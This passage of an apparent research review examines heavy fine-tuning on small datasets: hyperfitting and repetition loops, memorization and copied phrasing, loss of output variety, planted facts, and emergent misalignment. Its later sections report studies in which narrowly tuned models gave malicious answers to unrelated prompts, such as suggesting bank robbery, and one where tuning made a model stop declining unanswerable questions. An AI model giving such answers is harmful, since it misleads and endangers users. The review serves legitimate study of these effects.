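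The third experiment compared kinds of training text. Raters scored Llama 3.1 8B at 24.2% untuned, 40.7% after fiction, 50.9% after Wikipedia articles and 66.3% after BBC News. The news-trained model scored highest on all three kinds of opening, and it beat the fiction-trained model at continuing fiction by 59.3% to 41.0%. The news text evidently helped for some reason other than a match between training and test topics. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the order experiment doesn't show how much the ratings would vary between runs.

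Hyperfitted models write less repetitively even on topics and in formats unlike their training examples, so the change meets the definition of a disposition. However, training on stories, encyclopedia articles or news reports produced the same effect, and none of these texts was written to teach it. Because nearly any competent text can produce the effect, it is poor evidence that heavy tuning instills traits particular to a dataset, such as politeness or caution. If anything, the distinctive features of the stories seem to have transferred little. Given the opening of a news item about a vaccine, the model trained on fiction continued in plain news prose, with quotations from the doctor.

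The experiments also don't compare many passes over a few examples with one pass over many, which Kopiczko and colleagues did for reasoning. Here, the single pass would take 5,000 updates on 40,000 different passages. The experiments don't include that run, so the improvement could come from repetition or just from further training on well-written text. The experiment with 16 passages shows that the improvement doesn't require a great variety of text, but it doesn't show that repetition works better than variety.

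### Why the top choice improves

Carlsson and colleagues propose a hypothesis they call top-rank encouragement. The loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token, not on which token ranks first. If the right token has a probability of 0.3, the loss is the same whether it ranks first or behind a bad token at 0.5. Once its probability passes 0.5, no other token can rank above it. Training to near-zero loss therefore puts an acceptable token first almost everywhere in the training set. The hypothesis is that the model learns a general tendency to rank acceptable tokens first, which carries over to new text. They present this as speculation and do not test it.

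*Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines what hyperfitting changes inside the model. It also used 2,000 training samples, but trained for 260 epochs instead of 20. Most of the analysis covers TinyLlama, with three other models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters as checks.

**Confidence.** A model computes a score $z_i$ for each token and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

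The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and lowering it makes the highest-scoring token more probable. If two tokens score 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at $T = 1$, and 0.88 and 0.12 at $T = 0.5$. Li and colleagues lowered the untuned model's temperature to about 0.59, which brought its entropy down to the hyperfitted model's level. At that temperature, the untuned model's type-token ratio (TTR) over 30 texts of 256 tokens was 0.397, compared with 0.684 for the hyperfitted model.

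The result of this control was almost certain in advance, because temperature never changes which score is highest. Greedy decoding therefore picks the same tokens at any temperature, and the TTR at $T = 1$ was 0.400. The change in greedy output had already established that hyperfitting does more than raise confidence, and this comparison confirms it.

Hyperfitting must therefore change the order of the tokens, a change Li and colleagues call rank reordering. They checked where the untuned model ranked 256 tokens that the hyperfitted TinyLlama had chosen. It ranked 60.9% of them first, 26.2% from second to tenth, and 12.9% below tenth, in a few cases below 200th. Only about 33 tokens ranked below tenth, so their true share could easily be anywhere from 9% to 18%.

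When Li and colleagues gave several models fixed human-written text, 6 to 13% of the preferred tokens came from below tenth place, and only a small fraction of those avoided a repetition. Most of the reordering therefore seems to have other effects. But one changed word can be enough to keep a text out of a loop, so those few low-ranked tokens might still prevent most of the loops.

**Context.** The model might simply have acquired a liking for certain words. To test this, Li and colleagues found the 500 tokens that had risen most in rank, averaged the change in their scores, and added a fraction of that average to the untuned model's scores in every context. The table shows TTR and bigram repetition, the share of adjacent token pairs that repeat, over 20 texts:

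| Model | TTR | Bigram repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.449 | 0.588 |
| Untuned plus 1% of the average change | 0.409 | 0.609 |
| Untuned plus 50% of the average change | 0.215 | 0.706 |
| Hyperfitted | 0.679 | 0.136 |

A fixed preference made the loops worse, so which words become more likely must depend on the context. The difference at 1% is within the margin of error, and no experiment tested the full change, but the trend goes against the fixed-preference explanation. This is also some evidence against a crude template, because a model that had only learned to favour its training vocabulary would behave more like the middle rows.

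Li and colleagues compared the activations of the two TinyLlama models layer by layer and found the largest difference in the last layer. In the first ten layers, the two models' activations pointed in much the same direction. The distance between them grew gradually to 22.0 by layer 21, then jumped to 81.6 at layer 22, the last. The activations there also spread over more directions. The participation ratio, which measures this spread, is the effective rank $R_0$ from the theory of benign overfitting, computed on activations instead of inputs. It rose by about 81 in TinyLlama's last layer and by 18 to 36 in the other three models. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra directions let the model separate rare words that it previously lumped together. The measurements are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because choosing more varied words could also widen the spread.

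A more direct test is to train only the end of the network. Late-Stage LoRA puts the small trainable additions in the last five layers and leaves the others alone, which cuts the number of trained parameters by about 80%. Bigram repetition came out as follows:

| Model | Untuned | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, all layers | Late-Stage LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.592 | 0.140 | 0.331 | 0.345 |
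| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.248 | 0.213 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.704 | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.242 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.657 | 0.235 | 0.209 | 0.216 |

Training only the last layers evidently reduces repetition about as well as applying LoRA to the whole network. Training those layers may not be necessary, since nobody trained the early layers alone for comparison. Full fine-tuning barely reduced bigram repetition in Qwen2.5-1.5B, although the type-token ratio (TTR) rose from 0.315 to 0.434, so near-zero loss doesn't reliably prevent loops.

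### Larger models and chat models

Carlsson and colleagues found a clear gain in human ratings at 70 billion parameters, but the study of the mechanism includes no model above eight billion. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, Li and colleagues report bigram repetition of 0.166 with LoRA on all layers and 0.182 with Late-Stage LoRA. They give no figure for the untuned model, so the size of the improvement is unknown. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Late-Stage figures for entropy, TTR, repetition and agreement with the untuned model all match those for Qwen2.5-1.5B to within 0.001. This looks like a copying error, so it is safer to disregard the 7B figures.

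The improvement is probably small in chat models, because ordinary post-training already removes most loops. Hyperfitting raised the untuned DeepSeek 7B's TTR from 0.322 to 0.605, but it raised the TTR of DeepSeek's own chat version only from 0.562 to 0.633. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* likewise found little looping in several instruction-tuned models. Loops are still fairly common without the usual chat formatting. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) counted degenerate text in 6.8% of such outputs, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for Qwen's.

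Researchers disagree about whether models fall into loops because their training text is repetitive. Carlsson and colleagues doubt it, because hyperfitting an image model on 2,000 small pictures for 50 epochs also reduced repetitive patterns, and pictures contain no repetitive language. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared models of similar size trained on the same text. When each model could see only the last two tokens, one ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% of random starting points, and another from only 5%, so the training text can't be the whole explanation, at least under that artificial condition. Vera Zúñiga stresses that such a comparison can't overturn earlier experiments in which models trained on more repetitive text became more repetitive.

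### Knowledge and choices

Hyperfitting also made the models somewhat less accurate. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.4% to 58.9% and DeepSeek 7B from 46.4% to 44.5%. When judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, Llama's accuracy dropped from 85% to 39%, which is worse than guessing. With a few solved examples in the prompt, it scored 90% both before and after tuning. Evidently the model could still do the task, and the drop came mostly from answering in the wrong form. Carlsson and colleagues call the overall losses marginal but advise against adopting hyperfitting blindly.

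The human ratings can miss factual mistakes, because the raters only said which continuation they preferred. When asked to continue a Wikipedia article on the American senator John Breckinridge, the hyperfitted Llama 3.1 8B wrote a varied and confident account that wrongly said the Twelfth Amendment corrected the "three-fifths rule". The untuned model correctly wrote that the amendment made electors vote separately for president and vice president, but it also had Breckinridge serving in the War of 1812, six years after his death.

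The questions in the accuracy tests all have right answers. Neither team tested choices that reveal a value or an attitude, such as whether a model admits doubt, refuses a request or gives way to a user who is wrong. The houseplant model might well write long replies that no longer loop, but a rise in TTR gives no reason to expect it to pick "not sure" more often in the quiz.

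## How much of the output is copied from the training examples

Hyperfitted models rarely recited their training passages, though they reused more short phrases from them when the prompt resembled the training text. Whether that makes the output copied depends on what counts as copying. It can happen at four levels, shown here for the houseplant model:

| Level | What it would look like | How researchers measure it |
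|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | A long stretch of a training answer, word for word | Give the model the start of a training text and check whether it continues exactly |
| Borrowed phrases | "A local nursery may know better" inside an otherwise new reply | Count runs of words shared with the training set, or ask people to trace them |
| Structure | Thanks, then advice, then a disclaimer, in fresh words | Replace words with their parts of speech and look for repeated sequences |
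| General style | Long, polite, hedged replies on any topic | Compare length and tone, and how much replies to the same prompt differ |

A test that counts only exact matches can miss a lot of copying. Suppose a model reproduces a 20-token continuation of a training text, except for the tenth token. An exact-match test scores this as zero. A test for shared phrases might check every run of four, five and six tokens, 48 in all. The wrong token is in 15 of them and the other 33 match, for a score of 69%.

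Neither test detects paraphrases. Barbero and Gu (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. They found that models readily reproduced data from SFT and reinforcement learning, and that approximate string matching would have missed at least nine tenths of it. But comparing embeddings can also overstate copying, because two routine algebra problems have similar meanings even if neither was copied from the other.

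A style copied from the training examples is also a disposition if it appears on any topic and in new words, so copying is evidence of a memorized template mainly at the first three levels.

### Exact strings

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) tuned eight models, with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, on at most 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. After each epoch, they gave the model 12 to 20 tokens of a training text and counted the text as memorized if greedy decoding produced the next 20 tokens exactly.

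Memorization jumped in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity reached its lowest point, so stopping when validation loss starts to rise does not protect against recitation. Without countermeasures, the share of memorized texts averaged 12% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 26% for a 70-billion-parameter model. On instruction-following data, the type most similar to the data used in heavy small-data tuning, the shares were 14% and 30%.

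The definition doesn't exclude texts that a model could have completed before tuning, such as stock legal or medical wording. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training models on documents about invented events. The models could complete almost none of the documents before training, and almost none of the held-out documents afterwards. On the training documents, they exactly completed the last 50 tokens more often over the epochs. This suggests that the recitation in this experiment came from training rather than good guessing.

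Slack and Al Moubayed also found that, one epoch before a model memorized a text, that text usually had a higher phrase-overlap score than texts the model never memorized. They tried stopping training once the average score over the training set passed 20%. For a 12-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of memorized texts from 21.8% to 9.8%, but left task performance about 8% below the best it had reached. They got better results by adding a loss penalty for sequences on which the model had become much more confident than its pretrained version. With the penalty, the model memorized 6.5% of the texts and the performance gap was 4.3%.

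### Phrases borrowed from the training set

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues made an early attempt to trace a model's wording back to its tuning data. They tuned Llama 2 and other older models on sets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, always for three epochs, so the results concern light repetition.

Their first method compares token probabilities before and after tuning:

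1. The tuned model writes an answer by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the untuned model receives the same prompt and the answer so far.
3. The researchers note how the untuned model ranks the token that the tuned model chose. They call the token unshifted if it ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.
4. They also record the probability the untuned model gave that token, and the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models' full sets of probabilities are.

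LoRA shifted few tokens, mostly in the first 5% of each sentence. Using 52 or 326 times as much data made little difference. Full fine-tuning shifted far more tokens, throughout the sentence. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that LoRA mainly teaches a model how to begin a response, and that the rest of the response comes from pretraining.

That fits the elicitation reading, but the method can understate how much of the output is a template. Suppose the houseplant model opens with "Thank you for your question". The untuned model might rank "Thank" fortieth as the first word of an answer, so that token counts as shifted. But after "Thank", the untuned model would probably also rank "you" first, and so on to the end of the phrase. The method would then count only one shifted token, even though that token led to a whole stock sentence.

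Ghosh and colleagues then searched the training set for the words that tuning had introduced. After full fine-tuning, 81.2% of words beginning with a shifted token and 66.7% of words beginning with a marginal token appeared in the set. They interpret this as the model borrowing words from the training set, and suggest overfitting as a cause.

The search alone is very weak evidence of borrowing. The model was trained on Alpaca, whose 52,000 answers contain roughly two million words. If words were distributed at random, a word that occurs once per million words of English would have an 86% chance of appearing in Alpaca at least once, and common words would almost certainly appear. Showing borrowing would require a baseline, such as the share of words in the untuned model's answers, or in answers by people, that also appear in Alpaca, but the paper doesn't give one. The gap between shifted and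 marginal words suggests borrowing, but the two groups may also differ in how common their words are.

The next experiment is more convincing. Four experts with doctorates marked the phrases in the models' answers that were false or useless. About 72% of these phrases appeared in the tuning set, and a multi-word phrase is much less likely than a single word to appear there by chance. The experts then read the training items containing each phrase and judged whether the model had taken it from one of them. For full fine-tuning on LIMA's data and on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, they traced 87% of 1,000 sampled phrases to a related training item. For LoRA, they traced 13.9% of 500.

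One tuned model's output matched its training data in a way that is hard to attribute to chance. When asked for a LinkedIn profile template, the model wrote that it was "co-founder and COO at Studio Roqovan". The training set included a question about a game developer who held that position. The model had evidently linked the request for a professional biography to the one it had memorized, and it repeated the same job titles until the answer ended.

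The low LoRA figure is a partial baseline, because if the experts tended to see connections that weren't there, they should have seen them in the LoRA answers too. But the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which model wrote each answer, and they judged the connection by whether the two items shared a concept, which leaves room for interpretation. They also reworded some questions to remove the shared concept, and this corrected some answers but not others. A stronger test would be to delete the suspected training item, tune again and see whether the phrase disappears.

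The contrast also doesn't prove that LoRA prevents borrowing. Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, and LoRA usually needs a higher one to learn as much. Their settings gave only about 94 updates on 1,000 examples. The LoRA models may have borrowed less because they had learned less. If so, many more epochs could narrow the gap.

### Copied length and invented facts

Tuned models also copy the length of their training answers. Ghosh and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B fully on four datasets and had each version answer the same test questions:

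| Training set | Average length of training answers | Average length of the tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 2,504 | 1,164 |
| LIMA-Simple | 523 | 542 |
| Dolly | 358 | 494 |
| Alpaca | 270 | 417 |

The paper gives these lengths in tokens, but they are probably characters, since all 1,000 LIMA examples together contain only about 750,000 tokens. The order is the same in both columns, so three epochs were enough for the models to pick up this feature of style.

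The answer length a model has learned matters because the model can run out of facts before reaching it. When asked how the American states got their names, the LIMA model went through them one by one. It wrote that Idaho was named after the Idaho potato and Oregon after the Orinoco river.

To test this explanation, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers to about a fifth of their length, keeping only what was helpful and factual, and tuned the same model on the result, LIMA-Simple. The experts found that this model invented facts much less often than the one trained on the original answers. GPT-4 also scored LoRA versions of both models on a five-point scale. Shortening the training answers raised the factuality score from 2.94 to 3.16 and helpfulness from 2.89 to 3.70, while depth fell from 2.17 to 2.08.

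The prompts and the number of examples stayed the same, so the training answers must have caused the difference. But a shorter answer makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. The paper doesn't report errors per claim, which would show whether the model had also become more careful about what it asserted. Short training answers also didn't supply missing knowledge. The LIMA-Simple model's answer to the question about state names was brief but wrongly dated the renaming of New Amsterdam as New York to 1845.

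This result is hard to classify as either a disposition or a template. The LIMA model's long-windedness carried over to questions unlike its training data, as a disposition would. But it was a habit of form, and the model wrote at length whether or not its answers had any substance.

### Sentence patterns and loss of variety

A reply can use entirely new wording and still follow a familiar pattern. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) searches for such patterns by replacing each word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both become the same sequence: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. The paper defines a syntactic template as a sequence of four to eight part-of-speech tags that keeps recurring in a collection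 of texts.

OLMo-7B-Instruct used at least one frequent six-tag template in 97% of its film review summaries, compared with 46% for summaries written by people. Much of this gap arises because OLMo's summaries were longer and so had more chances to contain a template. OLMo used 0.041 templates per word, almost the same as the human rate of 0.040. Other models still used more templates per word than people did, with Llama 3 70B reaching 0.151.

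Three quarters of OLMo's templates were among the most common six-tag sequences in a large sample of its pretraining text, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that weren't templates. Text that fits the templates was also easier for the model to predict than other text by the first saved checkpoint, long before any fine-tuning. Shaib and colleagues conclude that models learn most of their templates in pretraining. The 34% is a better baseline than Ghosh's word search had, but it is imperfect because templates are frequent by definition, and a pattern that is frequent in one body of English is likely to be frequent in another.

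A repeated sentence pattern is weak evidence of copying from a small tuning set. A researcher would have to show that the pattern is common in the tuning answers, rare in the untuned model's answers and more common after tuning.

The same method can also catch copies in which some words have been replaced. Shaib and colleagues gave the untuned OLMo-7B the first 50 tokens of passages that occur often in its pretraining data. The model continued 5.3% of them exactly. When they compared parts of speech instead of words, the figure rose to 6.4%. In one of the extra cases, the original review called a film "shy, redundant" and liable to veer into irritation, and the model's version called it "timid, recursive" and liable to veer into annoyance. A heavily tuned model could reword its training answers in the same way, and a search for shared phrases would miss most of this copying.

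A related measure is how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same prompt several times. A model that has narrowed to a few kinds of answer will give similar replies. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3 7B. They measured variety of wording by counting different word sequences, and variety of meaning by the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

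SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models removed 62% of the variety of meaning in the model's outputs, averaged over 15 tasks. The developers then trained a copy of that model on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and variety recovered to 38% below the pretrained model's level. The broader data seems to have helped, although some of the recovery may come from the additional training itself.

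Variety of wording often increased even as variety of meaning fell. On story prompts, the final reasoning model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 before post-training to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was telling much the same story in different words. These figures include the effects of two training stages after SFT, but SFT caused most of the loss of variety in meaning. An automated judge preferred the final model's stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, so raters who see one answer per prompt could easily miss this loss.

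Asking instruction-tuned models for variety doesn't fully restore it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had models write stories that began "Once upon a time", sometimes after brainstorming ideas or with an instruction to write several different stories. Under every method, instruction-tuned models' stories varied much less in meaning than those of pretrained models. In most cases, the loss of variety was greater in larger models.

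A model's output can have low variety without being copied, because the model can settle on one good answer that no training example contains. On tasks with right answers, some of the loss of variety comes from the model giving fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions.

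### Planted facts

Facts that no model could have met in pretraining allow a cleaner test of what repetition leaves behind. If a tuned model knows such a fact, it learned it from the tuning set, which rules out elicitation. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, used OpenAI's and Google's commercial tuning services to teach models 50 facts from recent news and 150 facts about 25 invented people. They trained for 1, 10, 20 and 30 epochs. For updates to existing knowledge, such as renamed programming functions and revised medical guidelines, they used 50 questions of each kind and up to 20 epochs. The best score at any epoch was:

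| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: training question | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News: reworded question | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| News: same question, future date | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| People: training question | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| People: reworded question | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| People: comparing two people, before and after tuning | 37% → 30% | 35% → 29% | 34% → 39% |
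| Code: training question | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Code: using the new name in a line of code | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| Medicine: training question | 96% | 60% | 72% |
| Medicine: applying the guideline to a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |

Google's two Gemini models learned at most 6% of the new facts even in their original wording, so their results provide little evidence about what memorization leads to.

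GPT-4o could recite every news answer but answered only 56% of reworded questions correctly. For instance, it learned that the temperature at the first pitch of a baseball game was 103 degrees, but answered 93 when the question reordered the same words. The reworded test also used a different general instruction and removed the "Question" and "Answer" labels, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the missing format, since a memorized template would be sensitive to changes in format as well as wording.

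The model failed in the opposite way on future dates. For a game that hadn't happened yet, it should have declined but still answered 103 degrees. Before tuning, GPT-4o had replied "Unavailable" to the original question. All the training answers were definite, so tuning may also have taught the models never to decline, which would be an unintended disposition.

The OpenAI models memorized the training questions within 10 to 20 epochs, but their scores on altered questions kept rising until epoch 30. This is some evidence that extra epochs teach the models more than the exact wording. But most of those scores stayed low, and no model learned to compare two people reliably. Results also varied by model. After the same training, GPT-4o mini answered nearly all the reworded news questions correctly, while the larger GPT-4o got almost half wrong.

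These results may underestimate how well a tone or an attitude would carry over, because there are many acceptable ways to be polite but only one right answer to a factual question.

In FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues varied the form in which facts appeared in the training data. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events, list the details of each on a fact sheet, and turn each sheet into documents in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. Training on the varied documents improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about the events. Training on the fact sheets improved the answers least, although the models memorized the sheets almost perfectly. There were also far fewer sheets than documents, so each sheet was repeated more often. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of plain lists from that of heavier repetition, but heavy tuning on a small, uniform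 dataset combines the two.

Those runs drew only 5% of each batch from the invented material and the rest from ordinary web text. Validation loss fell before it rose, so for a time the model was still learning something general. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the share to 50% or 100%, they saw only verbatim memorization. Heavy tuning on a small dataset normally draws 100% of each batch from that dataset.

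The researchers also tried to separate learned facts from learned style, but couldn't. After training, the models did better on questions about events in the training stories, and slightly less so on questions about held-out events. The improvement on held-out events can't come from knowing the facts. The models may have learned which kinds of names and details are common in such stories, or the stories may have overlapped more than the researchers intended. Without the questions about held-out events, all of the improvement would have looked like factual knowledge.

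### When memorized text becomes useful

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, make a case for memorization as a first step. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, memorize 100 invented facts of one type, each written with a meaningless marker between two names, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". Then they trained it for one epoch on 50 of those facts phrased as an ordinary question, which gave the marker a meaning. Finally they asked about all 100 facts in wordings the model had never seen. For facts about authors, the results were:

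| Epochs of memorizing | Recall with the marker | Accuracy on new wordings after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Recall was already perfect at epoch 6, but four more epochs raised later accuracy by nine points. The average probability of the right answer also rose, from 0.41 after 6 epochs to 0.69 after 20. Extra epochs can therefore strengthen something that later training can use, even when the training score has stopped improving.

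After ten epochs of memorizing, the second step needed only eight epochs of training on one fact in one wording to bring accuracy on new wordings to 75%. The other 99 facts had appeared only with the marker, so the model must have learned what the marker meant and applied that meaning to all the facts it had memorized with it. The model didn't produce the memorized names when asked about unrelated matters. The result held in eight models with up to 14 billion parameters, and partly carried over to German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

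The model improved less at more demanding uses of the facts. After it learned who was whose mother and then trained on some of those facts in reverse, it could reverse 26% of the others. On a test that required combining two facts, accuracy was 14% with 0 to 15 epochs of memorizing and 36% with 20.

This suggests that further training can build on memorized examples, but it doesn't support heavy tuning as people usually practise it. Most developers who tune for 20 epochs on a small set stop before the second step, when accuracy on ordinary wordings averaged only 36% across five types of fact. If rote learning works for tone and attitude as it does for facts, a developer might improve the houseplant model by following the 30 epochs with one pass over a few differently worded examples on other topics, though nobody has tested this.

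### Which kinds of copying grow with repetition

Exact copying depends most clearly on the number of passes. It rose over the epochs in both studies that tracked it, and shared phrases were an earlier sign of the same process. But phrase borrowing doesn't require many passes, since Ghosh's experts found plenty of it after three epochs of full fine-tuning.

Models pick up general style sooner. In one study, models had taken on the length of their training answers within three epochs, and Olmo 3 lost most of its variety of meaning in an SFT stage of only two. Neither study measured the effect after a single epoch, but heavy repetition can't be the cause in either case. Repetition can narrow the output further, as it did in Ruan's models, whose wording became less varied between epochs 3 and 10.

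Structure is the least certain of the four, because most sentence patterns come from pretraining and nobody has tracked them across the epochs of a small-data run. Nobody has tracked stock openings this way either, though they would be easy to count. A researcher could record the first five words of each reply at every checkpoint, on topics far from the training set, and compare how often each opening appears there, in the training answers, and in the untuned model's replies. If the houseplant model already thanked the reader before reviewing a piece of code at epoch 2, stopping early would not prevent the habit. If the habit appeared only at epoch 20, when the model could recite the training answers, the extra passes would be the cause.

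## Tests of behaviour far from the training data

Searching a model's output for copied phrases can expose a template, but finding none doesn't establish a disposition, because the prompt may have given the model no occasion to use them. A more direct test is to train a model on one narrow subject and then ask it about something else. Wu, Li and colleagues did this with their few hundred reactions to everyday events. Most other studies of this kind test for harmfulness, which is easy for graders to recognize and rare before tuning.

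### Narrow training, unrelated questions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or with what developers intended.

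*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. They trained separate models on each kind of answer and gave them 44 test prompts, such as "hey I feel bored" and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first.

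Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not. Neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning itself can therefore explain the change. Loss of earlier safety training can't explain it either, because a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned. About a fifth of the test prompts concerned health, so part of the test was close to what the health models were trained on, but nearly all of it was far from the car models' training data.

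Misalignment rates differ a lot between studies. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, and its misalignment rate on general prompts rose from 0% to 40%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27%, 35% and 27% after training on medical, financial and sports data, using 168 prompts from outside those subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen datasets and found wide variation, with no clear link to model size. It also warns that a single rate can hide which behaviours changed, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in conduct.

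The composition of the data also affects misalignment. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that were bad. For health advice, 25% was enough to cause mild misalignment, but for code 75% was needed. Betley and colleagues held the number of updates fixed and found less misalignment in models that had trained on fewer distinct examples, repeated more often.

Harmless data can also have broad effects. In a follow-up on "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. Other researchers have produced misalignment by training models on expressions of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These cases resemble the side effects that Ye and colleagues found after training on ordinary-looking sets of 150 examples.

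Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, built two sets of chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, one from the most upvoted replies and one from the most downvoted. The downvoted replies caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused it too, which complicates the comparison with correct data. Wang and colleagues also saw mild misalignment, along with some incoherence, soon after they started training GPT-4o on ordinary human-written text. Some of the change may therefore come from a general weakening of the effects of the model's earlier training, which a control set of good answers written by another model might not reveal.

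### How the effect weakens with distance

A memorized template can't account for the bank robbery, because nothing in the car advice resembles it. But the tendency isn't equally strong on all prompts. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of subject and task separately by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing) to make twelve training sets of 4,100 prompts each. A model trained on one set was usually almost as misaligned when the subject changed, but less so when the task changed. Advice and tutoring were partial exceptions, since training on either strongly affected the other.

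Some of this pattern arises because some prompts leave more room for a harmful answer than others. A request to summarize a mathematics passage leaves much less room than an open question about a risky investment. Prompts that an automated judge rated as leaving more room drew more misaligned answers.

The format of the training data strongly affected misalignment even when the content stayed the same. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as short Python functions that returned the same advice. Training on reformatted data reduced misalignment in every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5% on average.

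They also measured distance directly. A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. For each of 822 prompts from real users, Li and colleagues took the untuned model's activations $a$ and compared them with the average $c$ for the training prompts:

$$d = 1 - \frac{a \cdot c}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

After training, prompts with a larger $d$ received less harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the untuned models. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well. With the advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, so distance is again confounded with the opportunity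 to give a harmful answer. This problem doesn't apply to the models trained on insecure code.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the common explanation that the model has adopted an evil character. When they told untuned models to act evil, harmfulness no longer fell steadily with distance. The correlation averaged −0.08 across the four models, but it was −0.66 in one and +0.69 in another, so the comparison is less clear than the average suggests. And a tendency that weakens with distance can still be a disposition, provided it appears well outside the training data. Many human habits are also stronger in some settings than in others.

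The large effect of small prompt changes is harder to reconcile with the disposition reading, since a stable trait shouldn't depend so heavily on a few stray characters. Li and colleagues made 200 variants of a question by adding one or a few random tokens to the end, which left its meaning almost unchanged. The spread in harmfulness scores across a question's variants was 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model.

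Recovery from misalignment can also depend on incidental features of the training data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI removed nearly all of the misalignment caused by insecure code with 35 updates, each on four correct examples. Correct health advice worked almost as well as correct code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar near-instant recovery in other models, but attributes it largely to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. It isn't known whether length also contributed to the OpenAI result.

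### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

A model that gives bad advice only about medicine would fit training data of bad medical advice well. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that models nevertheless reach the general solution more easily than this narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

The linear theory of interpolation suggests how this could happen. In an invented example, two internal features drive bad advice. A general feature is active at strength 1 whenever anyone asks for advice, and a medical feature is active at strength 0.2, only on medical questions. A medical question is then the vector $x = (1, 0.2)$, and training demands an output of 1. The smallest change in weights that achieves this is

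$$\hat w = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert^2} = \frac{(1,\ 0.2)}{1.04} \approx (0.96,\ 0.19)$$

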